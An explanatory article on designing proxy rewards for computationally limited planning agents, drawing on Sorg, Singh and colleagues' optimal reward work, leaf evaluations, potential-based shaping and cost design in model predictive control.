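# Shallow planning with a designed reward versus deeper planning on the true objective

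## What does it mean to give a planner a reward other than the one its designer cares about?

A planning agent is a program that chooses each action by predicting where the available actions would lead. Such agents steer robots and play board games, and in practice they have limited computing time for each decision. The designer can have the agent use all of that time to search as far ahead as possible for the outcome the designer wants. Alternatively, the agent can search less far ahead and maximise a different reward, designed to make up for what the shorter search misses. Researchers compare these options in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that act to collect a numerical reward.

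Singh, Lewis and Barto first defined an optimal reward function in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), treating evolution as the designer and fitness as the objective. Sorg's University of Michigan doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), adapted the idea for an engineer building a single agent and linked its benefits to the agent's limitations.

### States, actions and rewards

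The usual mathematical description of such an agent's problem is the Markov decision process. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) defines it by a set of states (each a full description of the situation at one moment) and a set of actions. Each pair of state and action has a probability for every possible next state and a reward, which is the number the agent receives for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on anything that happened earlier.

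The following example is constructed and comes from none of the papers. An agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0 and can step left or right, but stepping left from cell 0 leaves it in place. Reaching cell 10, which holds food, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives 0. The state is the cell number, and each action has one certain result.

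Rewards arrive at different times, so there has to be a rule for adding them up. The common rule multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value from a state s is the average discounted total that follows from using it:

```
V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]
```

In the corridor, the discount factor γ is 0.999. Food on the tenth step counts for 0.991 and food on the ninety-first for 0.914, so getting food sooner is only slightly better.

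### Looking a few steps ahead

If the agent has a model, meaning a prediction of which state follows each action, it can compare actions before taking any. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, use a very simple planner of this kind, which looks exactly d steps ahead. It scores an action a in state s like this:

```
Q_d(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max_a′ Q_{d−1}(s′, a′) ]
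Q_0(s, a) = 0
```

T is the model's probability of reaching the next state s′, and R is the reward the planner maximises. To score an action, the planner takes each possible next state and adds the reward for getting there to the discounted score of the best action from that state, which it computes in the same way with one fewer step of lookahead. It then averages these sums, weighted by T. After taking the best-scoring action, it repeats the calculation from the state it reaches. It breaks ties at random, so at depth 0, where all actions tie, the agent moves at random. At depth 1 it chooses the action with the highest expected reward on the next step.

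The second line of the formula makes the planner treat everything beyond depth d as worthless. In cell 0 of the corridor, all 32 five-step action sequences score 0 for a planner of depth 5, because none of them reaches the food. The planner therefore picks actions at random until it happens to reach cell 5. From there the food is within its search depth, and the agent walks straight to it.

The discount also affects that last stretch. With γ equal to 1, food in two steps and food in four steps would score the same, so a planner that searches deeper than it needs to reach the food could put off eating. Sorg uses a discount to prevent this delay in experiments where the designer's score has none, and remarks that this is already a small case of giving the agent a different goal.

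To find how long the stumbling takes, let t_i be the average number of random moves the agent needs to get from cell i to cell i+1 for the first time. In cell 0, half of all moves run into the wall, so t_0 is 2. In any later cell, half of the moves go right and the other half send the agent back one cell, so it has to return and try again. That gives t_i = 1 + ½(t_{i−1} + t_i), which simplifies to t_i = t_{i−1} + 2. The averages are 2, 4, 6 and so on, and they add up to (10−d)(11−d) by the time the agent reaches cell 10−d. Adding the d straight steps at the end gives an average total of (10−d)(11−d) + d moves.

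| Planning depth d | Action sequences compared per move | Average steps to the food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 91 |
| 2 | 4 | 74 |
| 5 | 32 | 35 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |

More depth helps, then, but the search doubles with every step of it, and the corridor is a mild case. If an agent has k actions and each can lead to C different states, the full tree of possibilities has (kC)^d branches at depth d. With four actions and three outcomes apiece, that is about 250,000 branches at depth 5 and about 3 million at depth 6. A machine twelve times as fast buys one more step. (In the corridor itself a planner could avoid most of this work by storing its result for each cell, as there are only eleven. The board game Othello has about 10^28 states by the estimate that Sorg cites, which rules out storing a result for every one.)

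Kearns and colleagues removed part of the difficulty. Their planner builds its tree from a fixed number of simulated outcomes for each action, instead of listing every possible next state. They prove that its running time does not depend on the number of states. The running time is still exponential in the depth, which they show is unavoidable without further assumptions. The depth needed for a guarantee is also large. If γ is 0.99 and no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, and a planner must look 459 steps ahead to guarantee that the rewards it ignores add up to less than 1.

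Practical planners therefore search unevenly. The best-known method is UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. It simulates one trajectory after another from the current state and records the average reward that followed each action it tried in each state at each depth. At each step of a new trajectory, it picks the action with the highest sum of this average and a bonus that is larger for actions with fewer samples. Promising actions get most of the samples, but the others still get some in case early bad luck made them look poor. Searching unevenly can save a lot of computation. If a planner could discard half of the actions at every level of a ten-level search, its work would fall by a factor of about a thousand.

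Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong action goes to zero as the number of trajectories grows. But in their tests on random game trees with B moves per position and depth D, UCT needed on the order of B^(D/2) trajectories to settle on the correct move. This number still grows exponentially with depth, though with half the exponent of a full search. A designer using UCT has to limit both the length and the number of trajectories to fit the decision time.

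### Judging behaviour and guiding it

So far R has been the designer's own reward, but the planner doesn't require this. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) distinguish two roles of a reward. It evaluates behaviour when the designer uses it to judge whether the agent did well, and it guides behaviour when the planner uses it to choose actions. Reinforcement learning conventionally uses one function for both. If the designer uses separate functions, the one that evaluates is called the designer's objective (or true objective), and the one that guides is called a proxy reward.

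Sorg gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win. The designer could reward the program only for winning, but wins are rare and come at the end of long games, which makes them hard to plan for. It might help to also reward capturing the opponent's queen. The program would then treat capturing the queen as a goal in itself, while the designer, who cares only about winning, would still judge the program by games won.

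In the corridor, the planner can likewise be given the food reward plus a bonus of 0.01 for each step to the right. Right then scores higher than left in every cell, so a planner of depth 1 always goes right and reaches the food in 10 steps. A planner of depth 10 on the true objective is equally fast, but it compares 1,024 action sequences per move instead of 2. The designer still judges the agent only on the food and how soon the agent gets it, not on the bonus. But the designer had to know which way the food was to write this bonus, and someone had to work that out beforehand.

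The separation depends on two assumptions. The first is that a reward function can express what the designer wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that some reward function, with a discount that may vary from step to step, reproduces a designer's preferences over courses of events if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, which include the requirements that the preferences rank every pair of options and never form a cycle. The fifth governs how much a preference between two futures may shrink when the same event comes before both.

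The second assumption is that the designer has written the objective down correctly. Sorg states this assumption explicitly, after describing a self-driving car whose designer forgets to penalise driving on the shoulder. That mistake is a separate problem, because a designer who chooses a proxy reward in the sense meant here knows the true objective and departs from it on purpose.

### The optimal reward problem

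Once the two roles are apart, the designer has a choice to make, and Sorg states it as an optimisation:

```
R* = argmax_{R ∈ 𝓡}  E[ U_O(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]
```

M is the environment, and G(R) is the agent with R as its guiding reward. When the agent acts in the environment, it produces a history h, the full record of what it observed and did. U_O(h) is the designer's score for that history under the true objective. 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards the designer is willing to consider. R* is the candidate whose agent gets the highest score on average, over the histories that chance could produce.

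The formula for the optimal reward includes the agent, so the optimal reward can change when the planner does. In the corridor, suppose the three candidate rewards are food alone, food with the bonus for steps to the right, and food with the same bonus for steps to the left. A planner of depth 1 reaches the food in 91 steps with the first reward and in 10 steps with the second. With the third, it never reaches the food because it turns back every time it reaches cell 1. The second reward is therefore optimal in this set for that planner. A planner of depth 10 reaches the food in 10 steps with the first reward.

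Singh and colleagues had posed the problem over a distribution of environments, where Sorg uses one. The two versions are equivalent, because a single environment can begin with a random draw that settles which world the agent is in. One of their experiments shows how much the best reward can differ from the objective. A simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose only when it ate, but it could not eat while thirsty. The animal learned, but did no look-ahead search. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Water had no direct value for fitness, yet every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, and the best results came with penalties near 0.04 on a scale where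 rewards ran from −1 to 1.

Two general facts follow from the definition. If the true objective R_O is itself among the candidates, the optimal reward never does worse than R_O:

```
E[ U_O(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R*)⟩ ]  ≥  E[ U_O(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R_O)⟩ ]
```

The inequality holds because the best member of a set is at least as good as any other member. It covers only the true optimum of the set, and an arbitrary proxy can do worse, as the bonus to the left shows. Designers can usually find R* only approximately, by trying candidates and estimating their scores, and a noisy estimate can rank a bad candidate first. The inequality also leaves out the computation used in the search. Bratman and colleagues call it weak mitigation when a proxy beats the true objective with that computation ignored, and strong mitigation when it still wins with the computation counted against the same budget.

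An unlimited agent that maximises the true objective already behaves as well as any agent can by the designer's standard, so no other reward can raise its score. Sorg and colleagues conjectured this in 2010, and Sorg argued for it from the definitions a year later. What counts as unlimited depends on the environment. In the corridor, a planning depth of 10 is enough, because the shortest route to the food takes 10 steps and a planner of that depth already finds one that short. Sorg concludes that there is less to gain from designing a reward as the agents a designer can build get closer to unlimited.

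## Why can a limited planner do better on the wrong reward?

A limited planner can do better on a proxy reward because the proxy only has to lead to good behaviour when that planner, with its faults, tries to maximise it. If a fault pushes the planner's choices in a predictable direction, a reward that pushes the other way can correct them. Sorg points out that this result is not obvious, since a planner that is bad at maximising the true objective will usually be bad at maximising any other reward too.

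Which proxy works therefore depends on the fault.

| Limit of the planner | Typical behaviour on the true objective | Proxy that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Random moves when the reward is too far away | Bonus for actions not taken recently; heavier cost on where a plan ends |
| State leaves out something important | Repeated searches of the same place | Bonus that depends on the agent's history |
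| Wrong model | Repeated attempts at moves that don't work | Penalty for states the model predicts badly |
| Search stuck in a local optimum | A poor plan close to the first guess | Cost that makes small improvements lead to a better plan |
| No allowance for later replanning or learning | Early commitment, too little exploration | Credit for waiting; bonus for uncertainty |

### A short horizon

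Sorg and colleagues studied the first of these limits with a simulated bird that hunts worms on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and walls separate the corridors. There is always one worm, at one of the dead ends. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two. The designer's score is the average number of worms eaten per step.

The bird can move in four directions or eat, and it always sees where the worm is. It uses the depth-d planner described above, with a model that it learns by counting what followed each action. From the worst position, the planner must look 8 steps ahead to reach a reward. A shallower planner moves the bird at random from there, as in the corridor example.

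The proxy adds a bonus for actions the bird has not taken recently:

```
R(s, a) = β_E · [1 if the bird has just eaten, else 0]  +  β_c · (1 − 1/c)
```

c is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The bonus term is 0 if the bird took that action there one step ago, 0.5 if two steps ago and 0.9 if ten. When the worm is out of range, a planner with this bonus favours the actions the bird has gone longest without trying, so the bird searches the corridors systematically instead of wandering. Many exploration bonuses shrink as an agent gains experience, because their purpose is to help it learn the rules of its world. This bonus doesn't shrink with experience, because the worm keeps moving and the bird has to keep searching even after it has learned the rules perfectly.

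For each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the designed reward's best pair of coefficients in runs of 10,000 steps. They then tested the designed reward with that pair against the true objective over 200,000 steps, averaging the results over 200 trials. The designed reward did at least as well at every depth. In some cases it matched a planner that used the true objective and searched two levels deeper. With five actions per step, the deeper planner must compare 25 times as many action sequences, though this comparison leaves out the computation used to find the coefficients. Faster learning can't explain the gain, because the score is a long-run average.

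The gain disappeared at both ends of the range of planning depths. A planner of depth 0 never uses its reward, so no reward can improve it. From depth 8 on, the planner can always find the worm and does as well as possible with the true objective. Sorg expects the same pattern for other limits, with the largest benefit in between.

Control engineers have the same problem, but they usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. In model predictive control, the planner works out a sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first part and plans again from the new state. Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control*, analysed how the choice of cost affects the horizon that such a controller needs to stabilise a system. At each moment their controller pays

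```
ℓ(x, u) = ‖h(x)‖² + ε·‖u‖²
```

where x is the state, h(x) is a set of quantities that the designer wants to bring to zero, u is the control effort, and ε is the weight on effort. With a small ε, effort is cheap and the best controller brings h(x) to zero quickly. Most of the cost then falls early, where a short plan can take it into account.

This change of cost can shorten or lengthen the required planning horizon, depending on the system. In a minimum-phase system, the rest of the motion settles by itself if the controller holds h(x) at zero. Westenbroek and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the system, a small enough ε then makes the required horizon as short as the designer likes. In other systems, the rest of the motion doesn't settle by itself. For example, someone balancing a broom on their palm can't hold the hand still, because the broom would fall, and to move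 the hand right they must first move it left so that the broom leans right. For these systems, the required horizon grows without limit as ε gets smaller.

The cost on the last state of a plan can also compensate for a short horizon. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compares a hand-tuned controller with a learned one that has the same horizon. Training adjusted the weights in the planner's cost function, bringing the planner's estimate of total future cost closer to the cost measured over long runs. The weights on the final state rose sharply, in effect accounting for costs beyond the end of the plan.

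### Missing information about the state

In their next experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm only when both were in the same cell, and left the rest of the world unchanged. They also removed the limit on planning depth, so any remaining problem had to come from what the bird could observe.

With the true objective, the bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or about two in 200,000 steps. A bird moving at random ate about 1,200 in the same time. Sorg reports that the planning bird tended to get stuck exploring the same location repeatedly. This mistake greatly reduces how much it eats, because the place where the bird has just eaten stays empty until it eats somewhere else. But the bird's state doesn't include where it has been. Its model only records how often a move has led to food, and this estimate falls slowly with each failure, so the planner keeps choosing the same trip.

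The bonus for actions not taken recently also fixes this, for a different reason. The planner's state has no memory, but the bonus is calculated from the bird's history, so the reward supplies some of the missing memory. A corridor the bird has not visited for a while scores higher than one it has just searched. With the best coefficients, 0.989 on the bonus and only 0.147 on eating, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, or about 14,900 in 200,000 steps. Sorg explains that the bonus coefficient had to be this large because the bonus also had to outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby.

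Sorg and colleagues also tested an agent that tracks which places could still hold the worm and plans with that information. It ate 0.1153 worms per step. The proxy reached about 65% of that score without the larger state space, which takes a lot of computation to plan over. The comparison with the true objective is less informative, because that planner got stuck and did far worse than chance, and a designer who noticed could have made it act at random now and then. The random bird is a fairer baseline, and the proxy beat it by a factor of 12.

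### A wrong model

A model can also be wrong in some places and right in others. In the dark-room world, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners, and a dark room in the middle of the grid covers two cells. The bird's position sensor gives the same reading in both cells, so the model treats them as one place and its counts mix what happened in each. With the true objective, the bird repeatedly entered and left the dark room on the same side, because the model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. It averaged 0.0138 worms per step.

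The fix penalizes the bird for being where its model predicts badly. After every step, the bird compares the probability its model gave to each outcome with what happened, and keeps a running average of the errors. Each movement has a 10% chance of failing, and averaging keeps these random failures from counting as model errors. If the model gives a move a 90% chance of success and the move succeeds nine times in ten, the errors are 0.1 nine times and −0.9 once, which cancel out. In the dark room the errors don't cancel, because the outcome depends on which of the two cells the bird is in.

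A penalty alone would cause trouble at the start, when the model is bad everywhere. The proxy therefore also includes a small bonus for actions the bird has rarely tried, and this bonus fades with experience. The best coefficients were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for prediction error and 0.047 for rarely tried actions. With these, the bird took the long way around the dark room and averaged 0.0895 worms per step. The best agent that avoids the room averages 0.0903. Even that is not quite the optimum for the world, since a bird that kept track of its position inside the room could probably use it as a shortcut.

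The same proxy worked for a different modelling error. In the windy world, a fan in one cell blows the bird away from wherever the worm is, and any move the bird attempts in that cell fails 95% of the time. In the model, the bird's next position doesn't depend on the worm's position, so the fan can't be represented correctly. The bird tries to push through the wind when it plans on the true objective, but walks around it when it plans with the penalty.

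| World | Random moves | True objective | Best proxy | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 (tracks where the worm could be) |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 (best that avoids the room) |
| Windy | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 (best that avoids the fan) |

*Worms eaten per step, from the experiments of Sorg and colleagues.*

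Sorg and colleagues also swapped the rewards between the two worlds. The agent scored 0.0782 in the windy world with the coefficients tuned for the dark room, and 0.0896 in the dark room with those tuned for the windy world. Even with rounded coefficients of 0.25, −1 and 0.05, it came close to the best score in both. A designer can penalize prediction error knowing only that the model will be wrong somewhere, whereas the corridor's bonus for stepping right requires knowing where the food is. Still, this is a modest test of transfer, because both worlds are small and their layouts are similar.

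In all three worlds, the planner already looks ahead without limit. Spending more decision time on depth would not help, because the extra steps would come from the same faulty predictions.

How far a changed cost can make up for a wrong model is a question that Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, answer with a theorem. They replace the cost of each action with

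```
L̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · E[ V*(ŝ′) | s, a ]
```

Q*(s, a) is the true long-run cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. V* is the lowest long-run cost from a state, and ŝ′ is the next state that the model predicts. Suppose γ is 1 and an action has a true cost of 1 and leads to a state where V* is 6, so Q* is 7. The model wrongly predicts a state where V* is 4. The formula assigns the action a cost of 3 instead of 1, so the planner still gets the correct total of 7. If the designer also uses V* as the cost of the last state in the plan, the planner chooses optimal actions at any horizon, provided the values along the predicted path are finite.

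However, the formula contains Q*, and a designer who had Q* would not need a planner. The theorem therefore shows that a good proxy exists but not how to get it, and Gros and Zanon propose learning the changed cost from data. For a related problem, *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control* (2026) adds a penalty on the distance between the model's path and the real system's path, and looks for conditions under which this gives the real system's optimal control.

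### Local optima and later replanning

Robots with continuous movements can't list all their possible plans, so many planners start from one plan and improve it by small changes. This can leave them stuck with a worse plan. Suppose the first plan passes a parked car on the left. To reach a plan that passes on the right, the planner would have to go through plans that hit the car, so it stays on the left even if the right is better. A proxy cost can penalise the left enough that the small changes lead to the right from the beginning.

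Model predictive control also has a limit that comes from replanning at every step. The planner typically scores a fixed sequence of actions as though the car would carry it out whatever happened, but the car will replan when it learns more. In a constructed example, a car is behind a van that is about to move into the left or right lane, with equal probability, and will signal one step from now. Overtaking on the side the van moves into carries a penalty of 10, overtaking on the other side carries no penalty, and each step of waiting carries a penalty of 1.

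A planner that must fix its sequence of actions now can overtake at once, with an expected penalty of 5, or wait one step and then overtake on a side it has already picked, with an expected penalty of 6, so it overtakes at once. But a car that waited would see the van's signal, replan and take the free side, for a total penalty of 1. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for waiting, the planner's expected penalty for waiting drops to 4, and the car waits. The bonus must end when the van signals, because otherwise waiting would keep scoring better than overtaking and the car would stay behind the van.

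In *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested proxies for such limits in simulated driving. They searched for the cost function that, when used by a planner that looks only a short way ahead, produces the drive with the lowest true cost. They measured true cost on the path the car actually takes as it replans, not the path it plans at any one moment. The search tries out cost functions and compares the results, without calculating how a small change in the function would alter the drive. They found that the learned costs compensated for the short horizon, local optima and the failure to allow for replanning. In one example, the learned cost made the car delay its decision until it had more information, much like the car behind the van.

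Sorg derived a proxy mathematically for a closely related fault, which is failing to foresee one's own learning. His agent doesn't know the rules of its world. It gives each possible set of rules a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes more. An ideal planner would work out how every future observation could change them, but that is intractable in general. Sorg's planner instead averages all the possible worlds into one and plans as though it would never learn anything else. On the true objective, it undervalues actions whose main benefit is information. The proxy adds

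```
bonus(s, a) = β_R · σ_R(s, a)  +  β_T · √( Σ_s′ σ_T(s′ | s, a)² )
```

where σ_R is the standard deviation, across the possible worlds, of the reward for action a in state s, and σ_T is the same for the probability of reaching s′. Both measure uncertainty about the rules. They shrink towards zero with experience, even in a world where outcomes are random.

Sorg proves a guarantee for a version of this agent that replans only when it has tried some action often enough. With suitable coefficients, the agent acts within a chosen margin of the best policy for the real world on all but a limited number of steps, with high probability. The limit depends on what the agent knows at the start. If it knows that actions are deterministic, it needs to try each action only once in each state. This bonus follows from a bound on the error that the planner's shortcut causes, whereas Sorg chose the bird's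 bonuses by intuition.

### How far the test worlds can be trusted

Sorg and colleagues designed each foraging world to expose a particular limit and then chose rewards they expected to overcome it. Their experiments show that a proxy can overcome each limit, but not how often a useful proxy exists for an ordinary task. They also optimised the reward while leaving the agent's other settings fixed, so adjusting those settings instead might have produced some of the improvement.

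Their fifth experiment partly answers both points. It uses the acrobot, a standard test problem in which an arm with two joints hangs from a fixed point, with a motor only at the middle joint. The agent must swing the tip above a line one arm's length above the fixed point, and its score depends on how many steps it takes to do this 50 times. The true objective penalises every step equally. The proxy could also reward the tip's height, and the best version found was roughly the height minus 0.1.

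Sorg and colleagues varied how finely the acrobot agent divided the range of each angle and speed. The proxy helped at every resolution except the coarsest, which was too crude for the agent to make use of height. From many starting points, improving the reward helped more than improving the resolution. But the agent learns from trial and error, without look-ahead search. Its limits are in its learning method and how it represents what it has learned, so the experiment provides little evidence about planning depth.

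Better evidence for planners comes from video games that other people designed. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) gave UCT a learned bonus on top of the change in game score and tested it on 25 Atari games. With or without the bonus, the search was limited to 100 trajectories of 100 frames each. The bonus significantly improved the score in 18 games. In Q\*Bert, the average score rose from 2,706 to 47,599. A player who steps off the edge of the pyramid in that game falls for many steps before losing a life, so a limited search can easily miss the danger. The learned bonus is negative for the step off the edge itself. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the average score roughly doubled, the bonus is negative for continuing towards an enemy.

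The 25 games are not a neutral sample either, because Guo and colleagues left out games such as Pong and Boxing, in which UCT already gets the highest possible score. They also used Q\*Bert and Ms. Pac-Man to choose a setting of the learning method, which may inflate the results for those two games. In the seven games without a significant improvement, most scores barely changed, but the average score in Up'n Down fell by about a fifth.

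## Is a proxy reward more than a good evaluation of the states where the search stops?

Chess programmers have long made up for a short horizon with a leaf evaluation, which scores each position where the search stops (a leaf of the search tree). If a short horizon is the planner's only flaw, the right leaf evaluation fully corrects it, and no proxy reward can do better. A proxy reward can improve on a leaf evaluation when the planner also makes errors before it reaches the leaves.

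### From Shannon's chess program to exact values

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, began with a game where a perfect leaf evaluation exists. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from piles. To evaluate a position, a player writes the pile sizes in binary, one below the other. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position. Otherwise, that player can win. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 makes every column even and puts the opponent in a losing position. A machine that applies this rule to the position after each possible move can play perfectly while looking only one move ahead.

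Nobody knows such a rule for chess, and searching to the end of the game is hopeless. Shannon estimated 10^120 possible continuations from the opening position. At one per microsecond, a machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore proposed searching a few moves ahead and scoring the positions there with a rough formula:

```
f = 200·K + 9·Q + 5·R + 3·(B + N) + P − 0.5·W + 0.1·M
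```

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P count the pieces from king to pawn, W counts pawns with certain weaknesses, and M counts legal moves. The king's weight is large enough that winning the king outweighs all the other terms together. The program picks the move for White that gives the highest score if Black chooses the reply with the lowest score.

Shannon warned that the formula works only in quiet positions. If the search stops just after White has taken Black's queen in an exchange, the formula puts White a queen ahead, even though Black will take White's queen on the next move. A leaf evaluation can therefore be badly wrong at one depth and about right one move deeper.

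In the planner of the earlier sections, a leaf evaluation L changes a single line. The score at depth 0 becomes Q_0(s, a) = L(s) instead of 0. The traditional ideal for L is V\*(s), the discounted total that the best policy would collect from s under the true objective. V\* satisfies

```
V*(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R_O(s, a, s′) + γ · V*(s′) ]
```

because the best course from s is the best next action followed by the best course from wherever it leads. With V\* at the leaves, a planner of depth 1 scores each action by the sum on the right, which is the action's true long-run value. The highest of these scores is V\*(s) again. A planner of depth 2 therefore puts the same numbers into the same formula as a planner of depth 1 and gets the same scores, and so does a planner of any greater depth.

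In cell 0 of the corridor, for example, a depth-1 planner with these leaf values scores a step to the right at 0.991 and a step to the left at 0.990, so it goes right even though the food is ten steps away.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011), conclude that a designed reward can't beat the best leaf evaluation when the planner's calculations up to the horizon are exact. This applies to the shallow planner that hunted visible worms, once its model was accurate. Using the exact values, V\*, at the leaves would have fixed that planner at any depth of 1 or more. But computing V\* requires solving the whole task, whereas the bonus for actions not taken recently had only two coefficients to tune. Designers usually have to use an approximation, such as the heavier weights on the final state in the humanoid walking controller.

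### The same ranking from rewards alone

A designer can get the effect of any leaf evaluation without touching the leaves. The trick is to add a potential-based reward, which pays the agent at every step for the discounted change in L:

```
R_L(s, a, s′) = R_O(s, a, s′) + γ·L(s′) − L(s)
```

Take a plan of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The planner discounts the second bonus by γ and the third by γ², so the bonuses add up to

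```
[γ·L(s₁) − L(s₀)] + [γ²·L(s₂) − γ·L(s₁)] + [γ³·L(s₃) − γ²·L(s₂)]
   = γ³·L(s₃) − L(s₀)
```

Every term in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The same cancellation happens at any length H:

```
Σ γ^t · R_L  =  Σ γ^t · R_O  +  γ^H · L(s_H)  −  L(s₀)        (t = 0, …, H−1)
```

The first two terms on the right are what a planner with the leaf evaluation L computes. The last term depends only on the current state, so it is the same for every plan and can't affect which plan scores highest. If outcomes are random, the score of each possible history shifts by this amount, and so does the average. The argument also works in reverse, so any potential-based reward can be converted into a leaf evaluation.

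The two methods are equivalent even in their mistakes. Suppose a chess program uses Shannon's formula as L with no discount. It gains 9 for taking Black's queen and loses 9 when Black retakes, so an exchange of queens totals zero. If the search stops between the two captures, the program counts only the gain, as it would if it applied the formula at the leaves.

Sorg and colleagues caution that two reward schemes that rank all plans in the same order could still lead an approximate algorithm to different choices, because the algorithm doesn't compare all plans. This doesn't happen with the planners in their experiments, because at any state inside the tree, the potential shifts the scores of all actions by the same amount, which leaves the algorithm's comparisons unchanged.

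A similar result holds for agents that learn from experience without searching. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that instead starts with the potential added to its initial estimates. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of action-selection rules, their behaviour is indistinguishable.

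### Two paths to the same place

A general reward can distinguish between plans that every leaf evaluation scores equally. Sorg and colleagues prove this with two paths from s₁ to s₃, one through s₂ and the other through s₄. The true objective gives 0 on both. Because the paths have the same length and endpoints, a potential-based reward built from a leaf evaluation L gives them the same total, −L(s₁) + γ²·L(s₃), whatever L is. A general reward can give −1 for entering s₄ and 0 for entering s₂, so that the planner chooses the path through s₂.

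General rewards can therefore do everything that leaf evaluations can, and more. Sorg points out that a designer who is free to choose any reward gains nothing by also tuning a leaf evaluation.

The designer has no preference between the two paths, and a planner that calculates exactly would have no reason to prefer one either. The extra freedom to distinguish between them is therefore useful only if the planner misjudges one of the paths, for instance because s₄ lies beside a hazard whose risk the planner estimates poorly.

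### What policy invariance guarantees

Many designers nevertheless use only potential-based rewards, because *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding such a reward never changes which policies are optimal. The telescoping sum shows why. If L is bounded and γ is below 1, γ^H·L(s_H) shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, so the value of every policy from a given state s shifts by the same amount, −L(s).

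Conversely, Ng and colleagues prove that for any added reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment and some objective for which it makes the optimal policy worse. A designer who knows the environment can make other changes without affecting the optimal policy, such as lowering the reward for an action that is never the best one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

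The theorem implies much less for a limited planner, because such a planner doesn't follow the optimal policy. Designers use a potential to change the planner's behaviour, but the change can be for the worse. Suppose the designer of the corridor agent sets L to −0.01 times the cell number, so that L is highest at the wrong end. A planner of depth 1 then stays in cell 0 forever. The optimal policy is still to walk to the food, as the theorem implies, and a planner of depth 10 does so because the food reward outweighs the bad leaf value.

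The theorem also does not imply that the best potential is the best reward for a given planner. Whether a general reward does better depends on the errors the planner makes inside the search tree.

### Errors above the leaves

Sorg and colleagues looked for such errors in sparse sampling, a method from Kearns and colleagues that considers a fixed number of randomly sampled next states instead of all of them. They tested it in Marble Maze, a five-by-five grid with eight pits and with the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a pit, and either event returns it to the start. Each move has a 20% chance of failing, and the agent then slips to either side with equal probability.

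Suppose a move past a single pit has a true 10% risk of falling in. The planner in the experiment drew two samples per action. In 81% of cases neither sample falls into the pit, and the planner treats the move as safe. In 18% of cases one sample does, and the planner estimates the risk at 50%. A leaf evaluation can't correct this even if it gives the exact value of every cell, because the error is in how often the samples reach each cell. A general reward can put a small penalty on the move itself, which the planner counts whichever outcomes it samples.

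Sampling also makes the planner too optimistic. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 but the planner's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher of the two estimates is 1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. The planner takes the higher estimate at every state in the tree, and this bias adds up as values pass from the leaves back to the root. Searching deeper therefore increases both the noise and the bias.

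Sorg and colleagues used a gradient method to tune two kinds of reward while the agent acted. One was a general reward with a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state. The other was a potential-based reward with one number per state, which amounts to a tuned leaf evaluation. They also tested leaf values from the exact V\* and from the agent's learned estimates of each state's long-run value. Each of 100 trials used a new random maze, and the planning depths ranged from 1 to 4.

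The general rewards did better than both the tuned and the learned leaf values at every depth, and Sorg and colleagues describe the final behaviour as near-optimal. With the true objective alone, more depth helped slightly. With V\* at the leaves, a planner of depth 1 did better than one of depth 3. This makes sense because V\* already accounts for everything beyond the first step, so the two extra levels could only add sampling error.

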